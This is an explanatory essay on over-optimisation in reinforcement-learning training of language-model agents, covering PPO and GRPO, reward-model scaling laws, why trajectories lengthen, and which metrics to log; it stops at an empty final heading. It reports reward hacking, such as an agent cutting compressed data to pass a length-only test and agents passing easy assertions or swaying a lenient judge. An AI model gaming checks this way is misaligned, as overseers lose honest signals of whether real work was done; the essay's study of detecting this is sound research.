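# Longer responses, more turns and truncation as warning signs of over-optimisation in agentic reinforcement learning

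## What an agentic training run optimises, and what over-optimisation means

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to an environment, such as a shell or a code repository, and reading the results. Many developers now train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the choices behind the high-scoring attempts more probable. Over a long run, the attempts tend to get longer. The agent writes more tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes), exchanges more messages with the environment, and reaches its length limit more often. In some runs the extra work solves more tasks, but sometimes the training score keeps rising or holds steady while the agent gets no better, or gets worse, at the work its trainers care about. Over-optimisation is training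 past the point where a higher score still brings better real performance. During a run, it can look much the same as useful training for a long time.

### A single attempt

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next token or action. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, including the prompt and every command and result. A turn is one model output followed by one reply from the environment.

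Suppose a coding agent has to repair a date parser that mishandles leap years. It lists the files and the shell returns the listing, which completes one turn. It then opens the parser, runs the tests, edits a line and runs the tests again. Everything it writes and receives stays in its context, the text the model can use when it chooses the next token, and the context has a limit. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a limit of 84,000 tokens to train a 122-billion-parameter terminal agent at Tencent. If the task description takes 2,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,800 on average, mostly file contents and test logs, the agent would run out of room in its 46th turn. The attempt, or trajectory, would then end even if the bug were still there. Truncation is when a limit on tokens, turns or time ends a trajectory before the agent has finished, and the truncation rate is the share of trajectories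 in a batch that end this way.

Compaction delays truncation. When the context reaches some threshold, say 70,000 tokens, the agent summarises its work so far (files read, fixes tried, tests still failing) and continues from the task description and the summary. If those total 5,000 tokens, it has room for more than forty further turns, but it loses whatever the summary left out. An agent with compaction can therefore take hundreds of turns without hitting the context limit, so a low truncation rate doesn't prove that trajectories are short.

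### A training step

Training is a repeated cycle of sampling trajectories, scoring them, working out which did better than expected, and adjusting the policy. In the T1 run, each step launched 560 attempts, each on its own task in its own cloud sandbox, and kept the first 512 to finish. When an agent finished or reached a limit, the sandbox ran the task's verifier, a set of tests hidden from the agent. The reward was the number of passing assertions divided by 20, so an agent that satisfied seven assertions earned 0.35 whether or not it had solved the whole task.

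A reward of 0.35 could be good on a hard task or poor on an easy one, so training algorithms subtract a baseline from it to get the advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens the model wrote in that trajectory more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. The environment's replies, such as test logs, serve only as context, and the model is not trained to reproduce them.

The two common algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the trajectory so far. Under the settings that Yang and colleagues chose, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token, so tokens in the same attempt can get different credit. PPO also clips its updates by maximising, for each token, min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where A is the advantage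 and ρ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage more than 20 per cent above its old value in one step does not increase the objective further.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the critic, typically a network about as large as the policy. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and sets the advantage of attempt i to (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group). If two of eight attempts pass and the reward is 1 or 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the passing attempts get +1.73 and the failing ones −0.58. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task in that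 step. GRPO also cannot assign credit within an episode, a weakness that *Learning Without Critics* (2025) contrasts with PPO's step-by-step estimates. In the successful repair of the date parser, a pointless directory listing gets the same advantage as the edit that fixed the bug.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one step, but not how far it drifts over hundreds of steps, which has usually been limited with a KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the average, over the trained policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. *DeepSeekMath* describes a penalty on this quantity as the standard way to mitigate over-optimisation. Several recent recipes for tool-using agents leave it out, so no term in their objective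 pulls the policy back toward its starting point. *AgentMath* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Yang and colleagues switched it off because their frozen copy of the starting model routed tokens through different internal components from the policy, which made the divergence greater than zero before training had changed anything.

### Why executed tests are still a proxy

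The trainers want a working date parser but can compute only whether a list of assertions passes, so the number of passing assertions serves as a proxy reward for the repair. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem as compression, meaning that any scorer maps many different behaviours, including some bad ones, to the same number. They count unit tests among such scorers. A test suite is harder to game than a model trained to predict human approval, but it covers only what its author thought to check.

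*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gives some idea of how much this leaves out. It audited 8,862 attempts by frontier agents on five coding benchmarks, of which 4,487 had passed the official tests. For each passing attempt, a language-model agent listed the task description's requirements, wrote new tests for those the attempt might violate, and kept only the tests that the reference solution passed. A second agent removed tests that required more than the description did. Of the passing attempts, 1,545 (34.4 per cent) failed the new tests, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 per cent.

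Some of these failures were plain oversights, such as code for assigning to slices of an array that broke when the array was assigned to itself. One of the more brazen failures came on a task that called for a compressed snapshot smaller than a baseline, where the official test compared only the lengths. The agent cut the end off the compressed data until it was short enough, which left a file that nothing could decompress. It had added the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible" to the code. The 34.4 per cent figure depends on how language models read the task descriptions, although a replayable test backs each refutation. A training run that rewarded passes on this suite would reinforce the corrupt snapshot as strongly as a sound one.

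Human reviewers find a wider gap, partly because they judge more than the tests do. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests, even after adjusting for how often they rejected human-written patches that their projects had merged. Many of the objections concerned style and repository standards rather than function, and the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise. Tests can also reject valid solutions. In a 2026 discussion of coding benchmarks, OpenAI noted that tests written to validate one particular change can be too strict for judging other solutions to the same task.

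Trainers therefore estimate real performance with a held-out measure, a score the policy is never trained on. For T1 it was the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks separate from the training pool. That score also comes from running tests, so if the held-out tests miss the same faults as the training tests, both scores can rise while the work gets no better. A held-out measure is most useful when its scoring is stricter than the training reward, or at least of a different kind.

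### How over-optimisation became a measured quantity

Goodhart's law is the old idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements cost too much to collect at every stage of training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. At any point in training, they could score the policy with the gold model, and that score counted as the policy's true quality in this artificial setup.

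The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold score R fitted the form

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants fitted to the set-up. The starting policy scores zero by definition. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the score returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve runs like this:

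| KL divergence | d | True score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | about 0 |

At a KL divergence of 148, the policy has lost everything it gained from training. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the table also gives a fair picture of how a run progresses. The true score stays within 5 per cent of its maximum between KL 10 and KL 36.

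The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from KL 20 to about KL 106. Gao and colleagues found that β shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while α hardly changed, so training can safely run longer with a better proxy. This also means that a safe KL value from one training run doesn't carry over to another with a different scorer. Policy size had little effect on where the peak fell, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL divergence.

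Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early, and it also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds for agents, a run without a penalty loses a limit on how far the policy moves, but its trainers can make up for that by stopping the run in time, provided they can tell when to stop.

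It is unclear how well the formula applies to agents. The experiments used single answers to text prompts, without tools or multiple turns, and scored them with a learned reward model, whereas an agentic run uses executed tests. A learned model's errors tend to grow as the policy moves away from the answers the model was trained on. A test suite can score most behaviour correctly but still pass one exploit, and a policy that finds the exploit may change abruptly. I expect the rise and fall to carry over more readily than the shape of the curve.

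Gao and colleagues saw that more preference data helped, but found no clean law for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) derives a law in which the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so K should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested in the paper, justifies raising K by about six units.

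Aouad and colleagues checked the data half of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the predicted square-root form explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence at that size hardly distinguishes them. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, the square root did better by a statistically significant margin. The experiments picked the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers, or reweighted the samples, rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning. Picking reached a KL divergence of about 8 at most. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking does for the same effect, so the KL budget in the new law should not be copied into an agentic run. M also has no obvious counterpart where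 tests supply the reward.

### Reward hacking, overfitting and instability

Papers do not consistently distinguish over-optimisation from reward hacking. Wang and colleagues list "reward overoptimization" among the synonyms or near-synonyms of reward hacking, and Gao and colleagues treat over-optimisation of a reward model as a special case of reward hacking. A stricter distinction is more useful for judging a training run.

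Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case, a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. A hack can be visible in a single trajectory, as with the boat or the truncated snapshot, whereas over-optimisation is visible only when training reward and real performance are compared over the length of a run. A run may contain a few hacks while its real performance still improves. It may also over-optimise with no identifiable exploit, for instance when the policy learns to check its work so exhaustively that it passes a few more assertions in training but runs out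 of time on real work.

Overfitting is a failure to generalise from the training tasks to new ones, and it can happen even when the scoring is faultless. If the policy has in effect memorised how to repair the particular repositories in its training pool, its reward is accurate for those tasks but a poor guide to how it will do on others. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting, too, as a case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. An overfitted policy does badly when the training scorer is applied to new tasks, whereas a policy that has over-optimised a flawed scorer may do very well on them, and only a stricter judge will detect the problem.

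Numerical instability and poor critics can stall or ruin a run whose reward is perfect, and changing the reward will not fix either problem. T1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through 8 of 256 subnetworks in every layer. One software system generated the trajectories and another computed the updates. Tiny rounding differences between them could change the router's choice, so an update might adjust subnetworks that had not produced the behaviour. Yang and colleagues recorded the router's choices and the exact tokens during generation and reused both in training. The average gap between the two systems' log-probabilities fell from 0.021 to 0.013. In an earlier run with an untrained critic, subtracting the critic's predictions added noise to the advantages in 30 of 58 logged steps.

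### The plateau pattern

Trainers worry most about the plateau pattern, in which tokens, turns and the truncation rate keep rising while the held-out measure stays flat or falls, whether or not the training reward rises.

A flat held-out score is much weaker evidence of over-optimisation than a falling one. Scores also flatten in healthy runs, as the model runs out of things to learn from the tasks. On Gao and colleagues' curve, the score is nearly level on both sides of the peak, so a trainer cannot tell from flatness alone which side the run is on. Noise also hides small changes. With 89 tasks, solving one more or one fewer moves the score by 1.1 percentage points.

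The T1 run shows that a flat stretch in the held-out score can be misleading. The score stayed between 55.1 and 57.3 per cent from step 20 to step 60, a spread no larger than repeated evaluations of a single checkpoint produce. The training reward had levelled off by about step 50, while turns and tokens were still climbing towards roughly double their starting values. A trainer who read this as over-optimisation and stopped at step 60 would have missed the rise to 61.8 per cent at step 70 and 64.0 per cent at step 110.

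If the score drops by more than the noise and stays down over several checkpoints, neither slow learning nor a lack of things left to learn can explain it. The cause could be over-optimisation, overfitting or instability, and any of these is a reason to pause the run and investigate.

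## Why trajectories grow longer during training

T1's trajectories kept growing even though its reward included no term for length. Such growth can come from the tasks, the loss function, the reward or the environment. Much of the evidence comes from models that answer mathematics problems in a single response, so applying it to agents that take many turns requires some inference.

### The general rule

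A training step makes some attempts more probable and others less. If the attempts that gain probability are longer than average, average length rises, whether or not their length contributed to their success.

Suppose GRPO samples four attempts at one task and only the two longest pass. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the passing attempts and −1 for the failing ones. Suppose also that the update makes each passing attempt 10 per cent more probable and each failing one 10 per cent less probable.

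| Length (tokens) | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1 | +1 | 25% | 27.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | +1 | 25% | 27.5% |
| 6,000 | 0 | −1 | 25% | 22.5% |
| 8,000 | 0 | −1 | 25% | 22.5% |

Average length rises from 9,000 tokens to 9,200. If the two shorter attempts had passed instead, it would have fallen to 8,800.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the rule behind this arithmetic:

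change in average length = Cov(ω, length),

where ω is an attempt's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. In the example it is 0.1 × (3,000 + 1,000 + 3,000 + 1,000) / 4, or 200 tokens. Biologists know the rule as the Price equation and use it to track how the average of a trait changes between generations. The full equation has a second term, for traits whose value changes as the model changes, such as a pattern in its internal activations. A 12,000-token attempt stays 12,000 tokens long whatever happens to the model, so for length that term is zero.

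Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts contained hints of varying accuracy, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change in how much wrong hints swayed the model. The experiment did not track length, but the derivation applies to any property that can be determined from the output. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses a similar question with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

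For pass/fail rewards, the covariance between advantage and length is √(p(1 − p)) × (average length of passing attempts − average length of failing attempts), where p is the share of attempts that pass. In the example, that is 0.5 × 4,000, or 2,000 tokens, so the 10 per cent step produces a rise of 200 tokens. A trainer who logs the length gap between passing and failing attempts can often tell whether length is about to rise or fall.

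Length and success have to be compared within a task, because pooling tasks can reverse the sign of the relationship. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) report that one small reasoning model averaged 11,519 tokens for wrong answers and 3,518 for right ones on a set of 500 mathematics problems. They take figures like these as evidence that brevity goes with accuracy. But models write longer answers to hard problems and also get them wrong more often, so on any single problem the longer attempts might still be more accurate. A change in the mix of tasks can also raise average length while the policy stays the same, which is why Soubki and colleagues measured length on a fixed set of prompts.

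### Longer attempts that solve more

The benign reason for a positive covariance between length and reward is that some tasks need more work. An agent that reads the failing test before editing the date parser uses more tokens than one that guesses at a fix, and it probably passes the test more often.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (*Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, 2026) looked for this kind of search in Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one per token. They treated the last few tokens at each point in a response as the current "state" and counted the distinct states in each response. The number of distinct states correlated with response length at above 0.96, and accuracy improved as responses grew. However, the share of states that were distinct tended to fall, and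 they concluded that the model was filling the extra length with repetition instead of new reasoning.

Neither result is strong evidence about the quality of the search. A response can't contain many more distinct states than it has tokens, so longer responses will nearly always contain more distinct states. The share of distinct phrases also falls in ordinary prose as a text gets longer, because common phrases recur. Some repetition is necessary, as when a proof refers to the same variable many times.

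The intervention in the same paper is more informative. Wang, Yan and colleagues penalised wrong answers, but not right ones, for falling short of a target length, and also penalised repetition. Average accuracy rose by 4.4 per cent on tasks like those in training and by 2.7 per cent on others. At least for this model, encouraging longer failed attempts was compatible with real improvement, although the repetition penalty may explain part of the gain. Directly rewarding the number of distinct states led to reward hacking.

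If trajectories are growing because of useful search, passing attempts will be longer than failing attempts at the same task, and the held-out score will rise with length. Some newly solved tasks should be ones where earlier checkpoints stopped too soon. In the GRPO run, accuracy and length levelled off together, so the run did not show the plateau pattern.

### A loss that dilutes the penalty on long failures

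The loss function can make failed attempts longer even when long failures earn no more reward than short ones. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, then over the responses in the group. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a weight of −0.001, while each token of a 10,000-token wrong answer gets −0.0001 and is discouraged only a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, the same averaging favours brevity, because it reinforces each token of a short answer more strongly.

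*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), often called the Dr. GRPO paper after the correction it proposes, traced this bias to the division by length. It argued that the bias may partly explain why the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, grew longer throughout training. The paper also found this division in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's objective does not require it.

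Fatemi and colleagues object to this reasoning because a longer response has more tokens to add up as well as a larger number to divide by, so 10,000 tokens at −0.0001 each still sum to −1. They are right about the size of the loss, but the bias remains. The standard policy gradient sums the contributions of all the tokens in a response and multiplies the total by the advantage. Dividing by length gives the same update as cutting the 10,000-token answer's penalty to a tenth of the 1,000-token answer's.

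How much this raises the overall average is less certain. In a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, where each pair has one answer of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000, the update favours the short right answer over the long right one, and the long wrong answer over the short wrong one. Wrong answers get longer on average and right answers get shorter, but for a small update the overall average stays at 5,500 tokens. The shifts cancel at any pass rate if right and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths, because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group.

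*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) takes a similar view of GRPO. It argues that low accuracy pushes responses longer and high accuracy pushes them shorter, but that the effect in GRPO is small because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, which also clips whole responses and so removes many more tokens from the update. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) predicts that hard training sets will lengthen responses until the model solves most of the questions. For that to happen under GRPO, the contributions of right and wrong answers have to become unbalanced, which clipping could cause if it removed more of the contribution from right answers than from wrong ones.

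Training on failures seems to lengthen outputs in practice. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested two versions of a simpler method that resembles GRPO. The version trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one trained on right answers alone.

In a training log, this bias appears as wrong answers getting longer while right ones don't. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) measures the gap as the normalised difference between the lengths of correct and incorrect responses. Under GRPO, this difference was strongly negative for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, meaning its wrong answers were longer. The change in the difference over time is more useful than its level, since wrong answers tend to be longer anyway on a mixed set of problems. In a comparison in *R²PO* (2026), the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens over 100 steps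 of GRPO, while the average right answer stayed at 212. The sample was only 100 school-level arithmetic problems, so the 14-token increase might be noise.

Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length and by the group's standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses gradually get longer without becoming more accurate. Another variant, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group has the same weight.

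In agents, this bias can favour failed attempts with more turns as well as those with longer turns. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-turn version of GRPO for web-browsing agents that averages over the tokens in each turn and then over the turns. With an advantage of −1, each token in a failed attempt of 10 turns and 200 tokens per turn has a weight of −1/2,000. If the attempt runs to 40 such turns, the weight shrinks to −1/8,000. Within a single attempt, a token in a 1,000-token turn gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a 100-token turn. The number of turns and their length can grow at different rates.

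### PPO when most answers are wrong

Fatemi and colleagues make a separate argument about PPO. In its usual form, a setting called λ determines how strongly the final reward affects earlier tokens. The reward minus the critic's last prediction gives a final error, and each step back from the end multiplies the effect of that error by λ. At the common setting of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6 per cent of it.

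For a response of T tokens, they show that the average loss is roughly proportional to

−R / (T(1 − λ)).

With R = −0.5 and λ = 0.95, the loss falls from 0.01 for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens to 0.001 for one of 10,000. For right answers, R is positive and the loss is negative, so shorter answers have the lower loss. They conclude that PPO lengthens responses when most answers are wrong and shortens them when most are right.

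The result depends on several assumptions:

- λ is below 1.
- The only reward comes at the last token.
- The critic's prediction changes little from one token to the next.
- The implementation averages the loss over the response's length.
- The final surprise has the same sign as the reward.

The last of these can disappear during training. If every attempt earns −0.5 and the critic learns to predict −0.5, the advantage becomes zero and no longer pushes responses to grow longer.

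To test the argument, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every attempt earned a reward of −0.5. The responses still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. Useful search can't explain this growth, since no attempt succeeded. The falling loss is weaker evidence, because a loss divided by response length tends to shrink as responses grow.

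The penalty may lengthen responses more directly. At λ = 0.95, about 95 per cent of it falls on the last 60 tokens, which include the marker that ends the response. The update makes that ending less probable, so the model tends to keep generating tokens. Small changes in the chance of stopping have large effects on length. If a model had a constant 1 in 5,000 chance of stopping at each token, its responses would average 5,000 tokens, and halving the chance would double the average.

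The argument also implies that length should fall once the model trains on problems it can solve. Fatemi and colleagues ran a second phase of training on problems that the model solved at least occasionally. Responses became much shorter, and accuracy held steady or improved.

If this effect is at work, responses should grow mostly on tasks with pass rates near zero, and the growth should slow or reverse as those rates rise. The effect doesn't explain every PPO run. T1's advantages correspond to λ = 1, where the length term drops out of the formula and errors in the critic's predictions matter more. The effect also doesn't apply to GRPO groups in which every attempt fails, because all their advantages are zero. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on unsolvable problems, the reward part of the loss stayed at zero and responses did not grow.

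### Rewards that favour length

Sometimes the scorer gives longer attempts more reward. The classic evidence comes from reward models trained on human preferences or substitutes for them. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets of such preferences. On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to open questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 and the reward rose with it.

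"A Long Way to Go" meascures how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers by sorting answers into 20-token bands and comparing the trained model with the starting model within each band. Improvement within bands made up only 2 per cent of the total gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD, a set of conversations, and 53 per cent on Stack, a set of technical questions. On WebGPT and RLCD, most of the gain came from moving to longer answers. The 2 per cent figure is based on few answers of similar length, because the old and new WebGPT answers overlapped little in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the WebGPT answers much shorter, the share was still only 15 per cent.

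Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. Language-model judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for ordinary PPO. On RLCD the figures were 64 and 63 per cent. Any preference the judges have for long answers can't fully explain these results. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer WebGPT answers than the length-only training did, but the judges preferred those only 48 per cent of the time.

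A reward that counts passed checks can correlate with transcript length even though the test suite does not take the transcript as input. Suppose four attempts at a task use 10,000, 15,000, 25,000 and 30,000 tokens and pass 5, 6, 7 and 8 of 20 assertions. None solves the task, so an all-or-nothing reward would give GRPO no learning signal from the group. With partial credit, the rewards run from 0.25 to 0.40 and the advantages from −1.34 to +1.34, in order of length. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a difference of three assertions strongly favours longer attempts. T1's reward also gave partial credit, but T1 used PPO, which does not rescale differences within a group in this way.

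Whether that push is harmful depends on the assertions. If each one checks a separate requirement, the longer attempts have made more progress, and the agent may later learn to complete the repair. If some pass for trivial reasons, or the trainers have no use for a partly repaired parser, the agent can learn to keep passing easy assertions without getting closer to a repair. The training reward would then rise while the share of fully solved tasks stayed flat.

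Singhal and colleagues' comparison is easy to repeat on an agent's logs, but the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose short attempts earn 0.3 on average and long ones 0.6, and training raises the share of long attempts from 20 to 80 per cent. The average reward then rises from 0.36 to 0.54 with no improvement at any given length. The reward might favour length for bad reasons, but it is equally possible that the tasks need long attempts and the agent has learned to make them. Only a held-out measure can distinguish between these explanations.

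### Retrying when the environment blocks progress

Trajectories also grow because the environment can be unreliable. Yang, Wu and colleagues trained their browsing agent on live websites, which had pop-ups, redirects, bot detection and network failures. An agent that clicks a button and sees nothing happen can stop, look for another route, or click again. It may also write out its reasoning about why the click should have worked.

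The reward favours continuing over giving up. An attempt earns a positive reward only if it follows the required format and a judge, by default the language model GPT-4.1, decides that it succeeded. Repeated formatting errors earn a negative reward, and every other failure earns zero. An agent that meets a blocked page on its fifth turn therefore gets zero whether it gives up or keeps trying without success until its step budget runs out. Even if only one retry in twenty gets through, continuing has the higher expected reward. When a retry does get through, GRPO also reinforces all the failed clicks before it.

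The handling of context may add to this. Yang, Wu and colleagues discard old screenshots but keep all of the agent's earlier reasoning, which they found works as a compact memory. If the agent explains why a failed approach ought to work, that explanation therefore stays in its context on every later turn, where it takes up room and could encourage another try. The judge also reads the agent's final response along with the record of its actions, so training could reinforce arguments that a partial result counts as success if the judge rewards them.

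Web agents often need to be persistent, since a page that fails to load may well load on the next try. The trained agent set a record for open agents by completing 67.0 per cent of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses real websites. When reading the logs, it helps to distinguish retries that change something from those that don't. Near-identical commands after the same error message are a bad sign, as are long stretches of reasoning during which the page or repository stays the same. An agent may also repeat itself because compaction dropped the record of what it had already tried, in which case the repeats will cluster after each compaction.

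Sometimes trajectories grow longer because the environment has changed. If a website adds bot detection halfway through a run, attempts will lengthen regardless of training. The browser system that Yang, Wu and colleagues built helps identify such cases by recording whether a failure came from the website or the agent. Another check is to rerun the starting checkpoint on the same tasks. If its attempts have also grown longer, training did not cause that part of the growth.

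### Which causes amount to over-optimisation

Longer attempts are not over-optimisation if they solve more tasks and the held-out score rises with the training reward. Growth caused by the loss function isn't over-optimisation either, because the longer failures earn no extra reward. Fatemi and colleagues also distinguish this growth from reward hacking. It can still cause harm, for example by making attempts reach the context limit before they finish, but the remedy is to change the loss rather than the reward.

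A reward that favours length leads to over-optimisation once extra length keeps raising the reward but no longer improves the work. Retrying is useful search when it completes real tasks, but it becomes over-optimisation when it passes easy assertions or satisfies a lenient judge while the held-out score does not improve. Retries that earn no reward only waste tokens, though a biased loss can make them more common.

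## What to record during a run

Useful search, a biased loss and an unreliable website can all raise average trajectory length by the same amount, so the average alone won't reveal the cause. The table lists measurements that help distinguish these causes, in the order a trainer might add them.

| Measurement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Turns per trajectory | Average number of turns in an attempt |
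| Tokens per turn | All tokens in the batch divided by all turns in the batch |
| Total tokens | Turns per trajectory × tokens per turn |
| Model-written tokens | Tokens the policy generated, without prompts or tool output |
| Truncation rate by cause | Separate shares of attempts that hit the context, turn and time limits |
| Splits | All of the above for successes and failures, and for easy and hard tasks |
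| Percentiles | Median, 95th and 99th percentiles of turns and tokens |
| Tokens per success | Mean tokens per attempt divided by the success rate |
| Held-out score | Share of held-out tasks solved within fixed limits on turns, tokens and time |
| Tail of the importance weights | Upper percentiles of the shift in token probabilities, before and after tool calls |
| Collection counts | Attempts launched, completed and cancelled |

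### Turns and tokens

Total tokens can double because the agent takes twice as many turns or because it writes twice as much in each one. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), Du, Jiang and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter coding agent whose average response grew from 43,500 tokens to 90,900. Turns rose by 78 per cent, from 46.6 to 83.1, while tokens per turn rose by only 17 per cent. In the T1 run, turns rose from 10.4 to about 20.7 and total length from 11,500 tokens to about 18,300, so tokens per turn fell from roughly 1,100 to 880. Part of that fall comes from spreading the task description over more turns. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) also found that tokens per action fell slightly as interactions lengthened.

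Recording turns and tokens per turn separately also helps detect a collapse that could be mistaken for efficiency. In a failed run that Du and colleagues examined, average length fell from 12,170 tokens to 2,276. The number of turns fell from 18.9 to about one, while tokens per turn rose from 650 to 2,397. The agent had stopped calling tools and was writing its shell commands as prose.

Tokens per turn has to be calculated as the batch's total tokens divided by its total turns. If one attempt has 10 turns of 1,000 tokens and another has 90 turns of 100, averaging the two rates gives 550 tokens per turn. Multiplying that by the average of 50 turns gives 27,500 tokens per attempt, but the true average is 9,500. The result also depends on how a turn is defined. *LOGIGEN* (2026) counts rounds between user and agent, and the agent may send several messages within one round. *FC-SWE* (2026) counts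 messages that call a tool, including invalid calls.

Model-written tokens need to be recorded separately from the other tokens in the context, because an agent that starts printing whole files instead of excerpts fills its context without writing more itself. *FC-SWE* points out that two runs with similar generation lengths can therefore have different truncation rates.

If the agent uses compaction, the log should include how often it happened and whether it worked. In one of the Tencent campaigns, 98.3 per cent of attempts at a full summary failed because the requested summary didn't fit the context budget. The agents kept only a fragment of their history and repeated finished work. Yang and colleagues saw average turns rise from 22 to 30, and a length penalty would not have fixed the summary failures.

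### Why attempts end

A single truncation rate can leave out some kinds of truncation. The rate in *FC-SWE* counts attempts that reach the token budget, but not those that stop at the limit of 100 interactions. Metric names can also be confusing. According to WalkingLabs' *Training Metrics Glossary*, `response_length/clip_ratio` in common training frameworks is the share of responses cut off at the maximum length. The similarly named `actor/pg_clipfrac` measures how often PPO clips an update, not truncation.

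Context truncation often comes from bulky tool output, turn truncation from retries, and time truncation from slow commands or overloaded servers. Infrastructure failures need their own category. In one run that Du and colleagues diagnosed, the validation score fell from 0.556 to 0.150 because of a fault in task setup, and only 60 of 172 attempts reached the verifier. In another run, all 1,024 attempts ended after one turn because the software could not parse the agent's tool calls.

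The truncation rate can rise while a model improves, although some trainers treat a high rate as a warning of instability. In the successful LEGO-RL run, the share of validation tasks solved rose from 63.8 to 68.6 per cent, while the share of attempts that used up their budget while repeating themselves rose from 1.6 to 5.4 per cent (from 8 to 27 of 500 tasks). The counts of repetitive attempts are approximate because a rule inferred them from repetition in the logs.

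### Splits and tails

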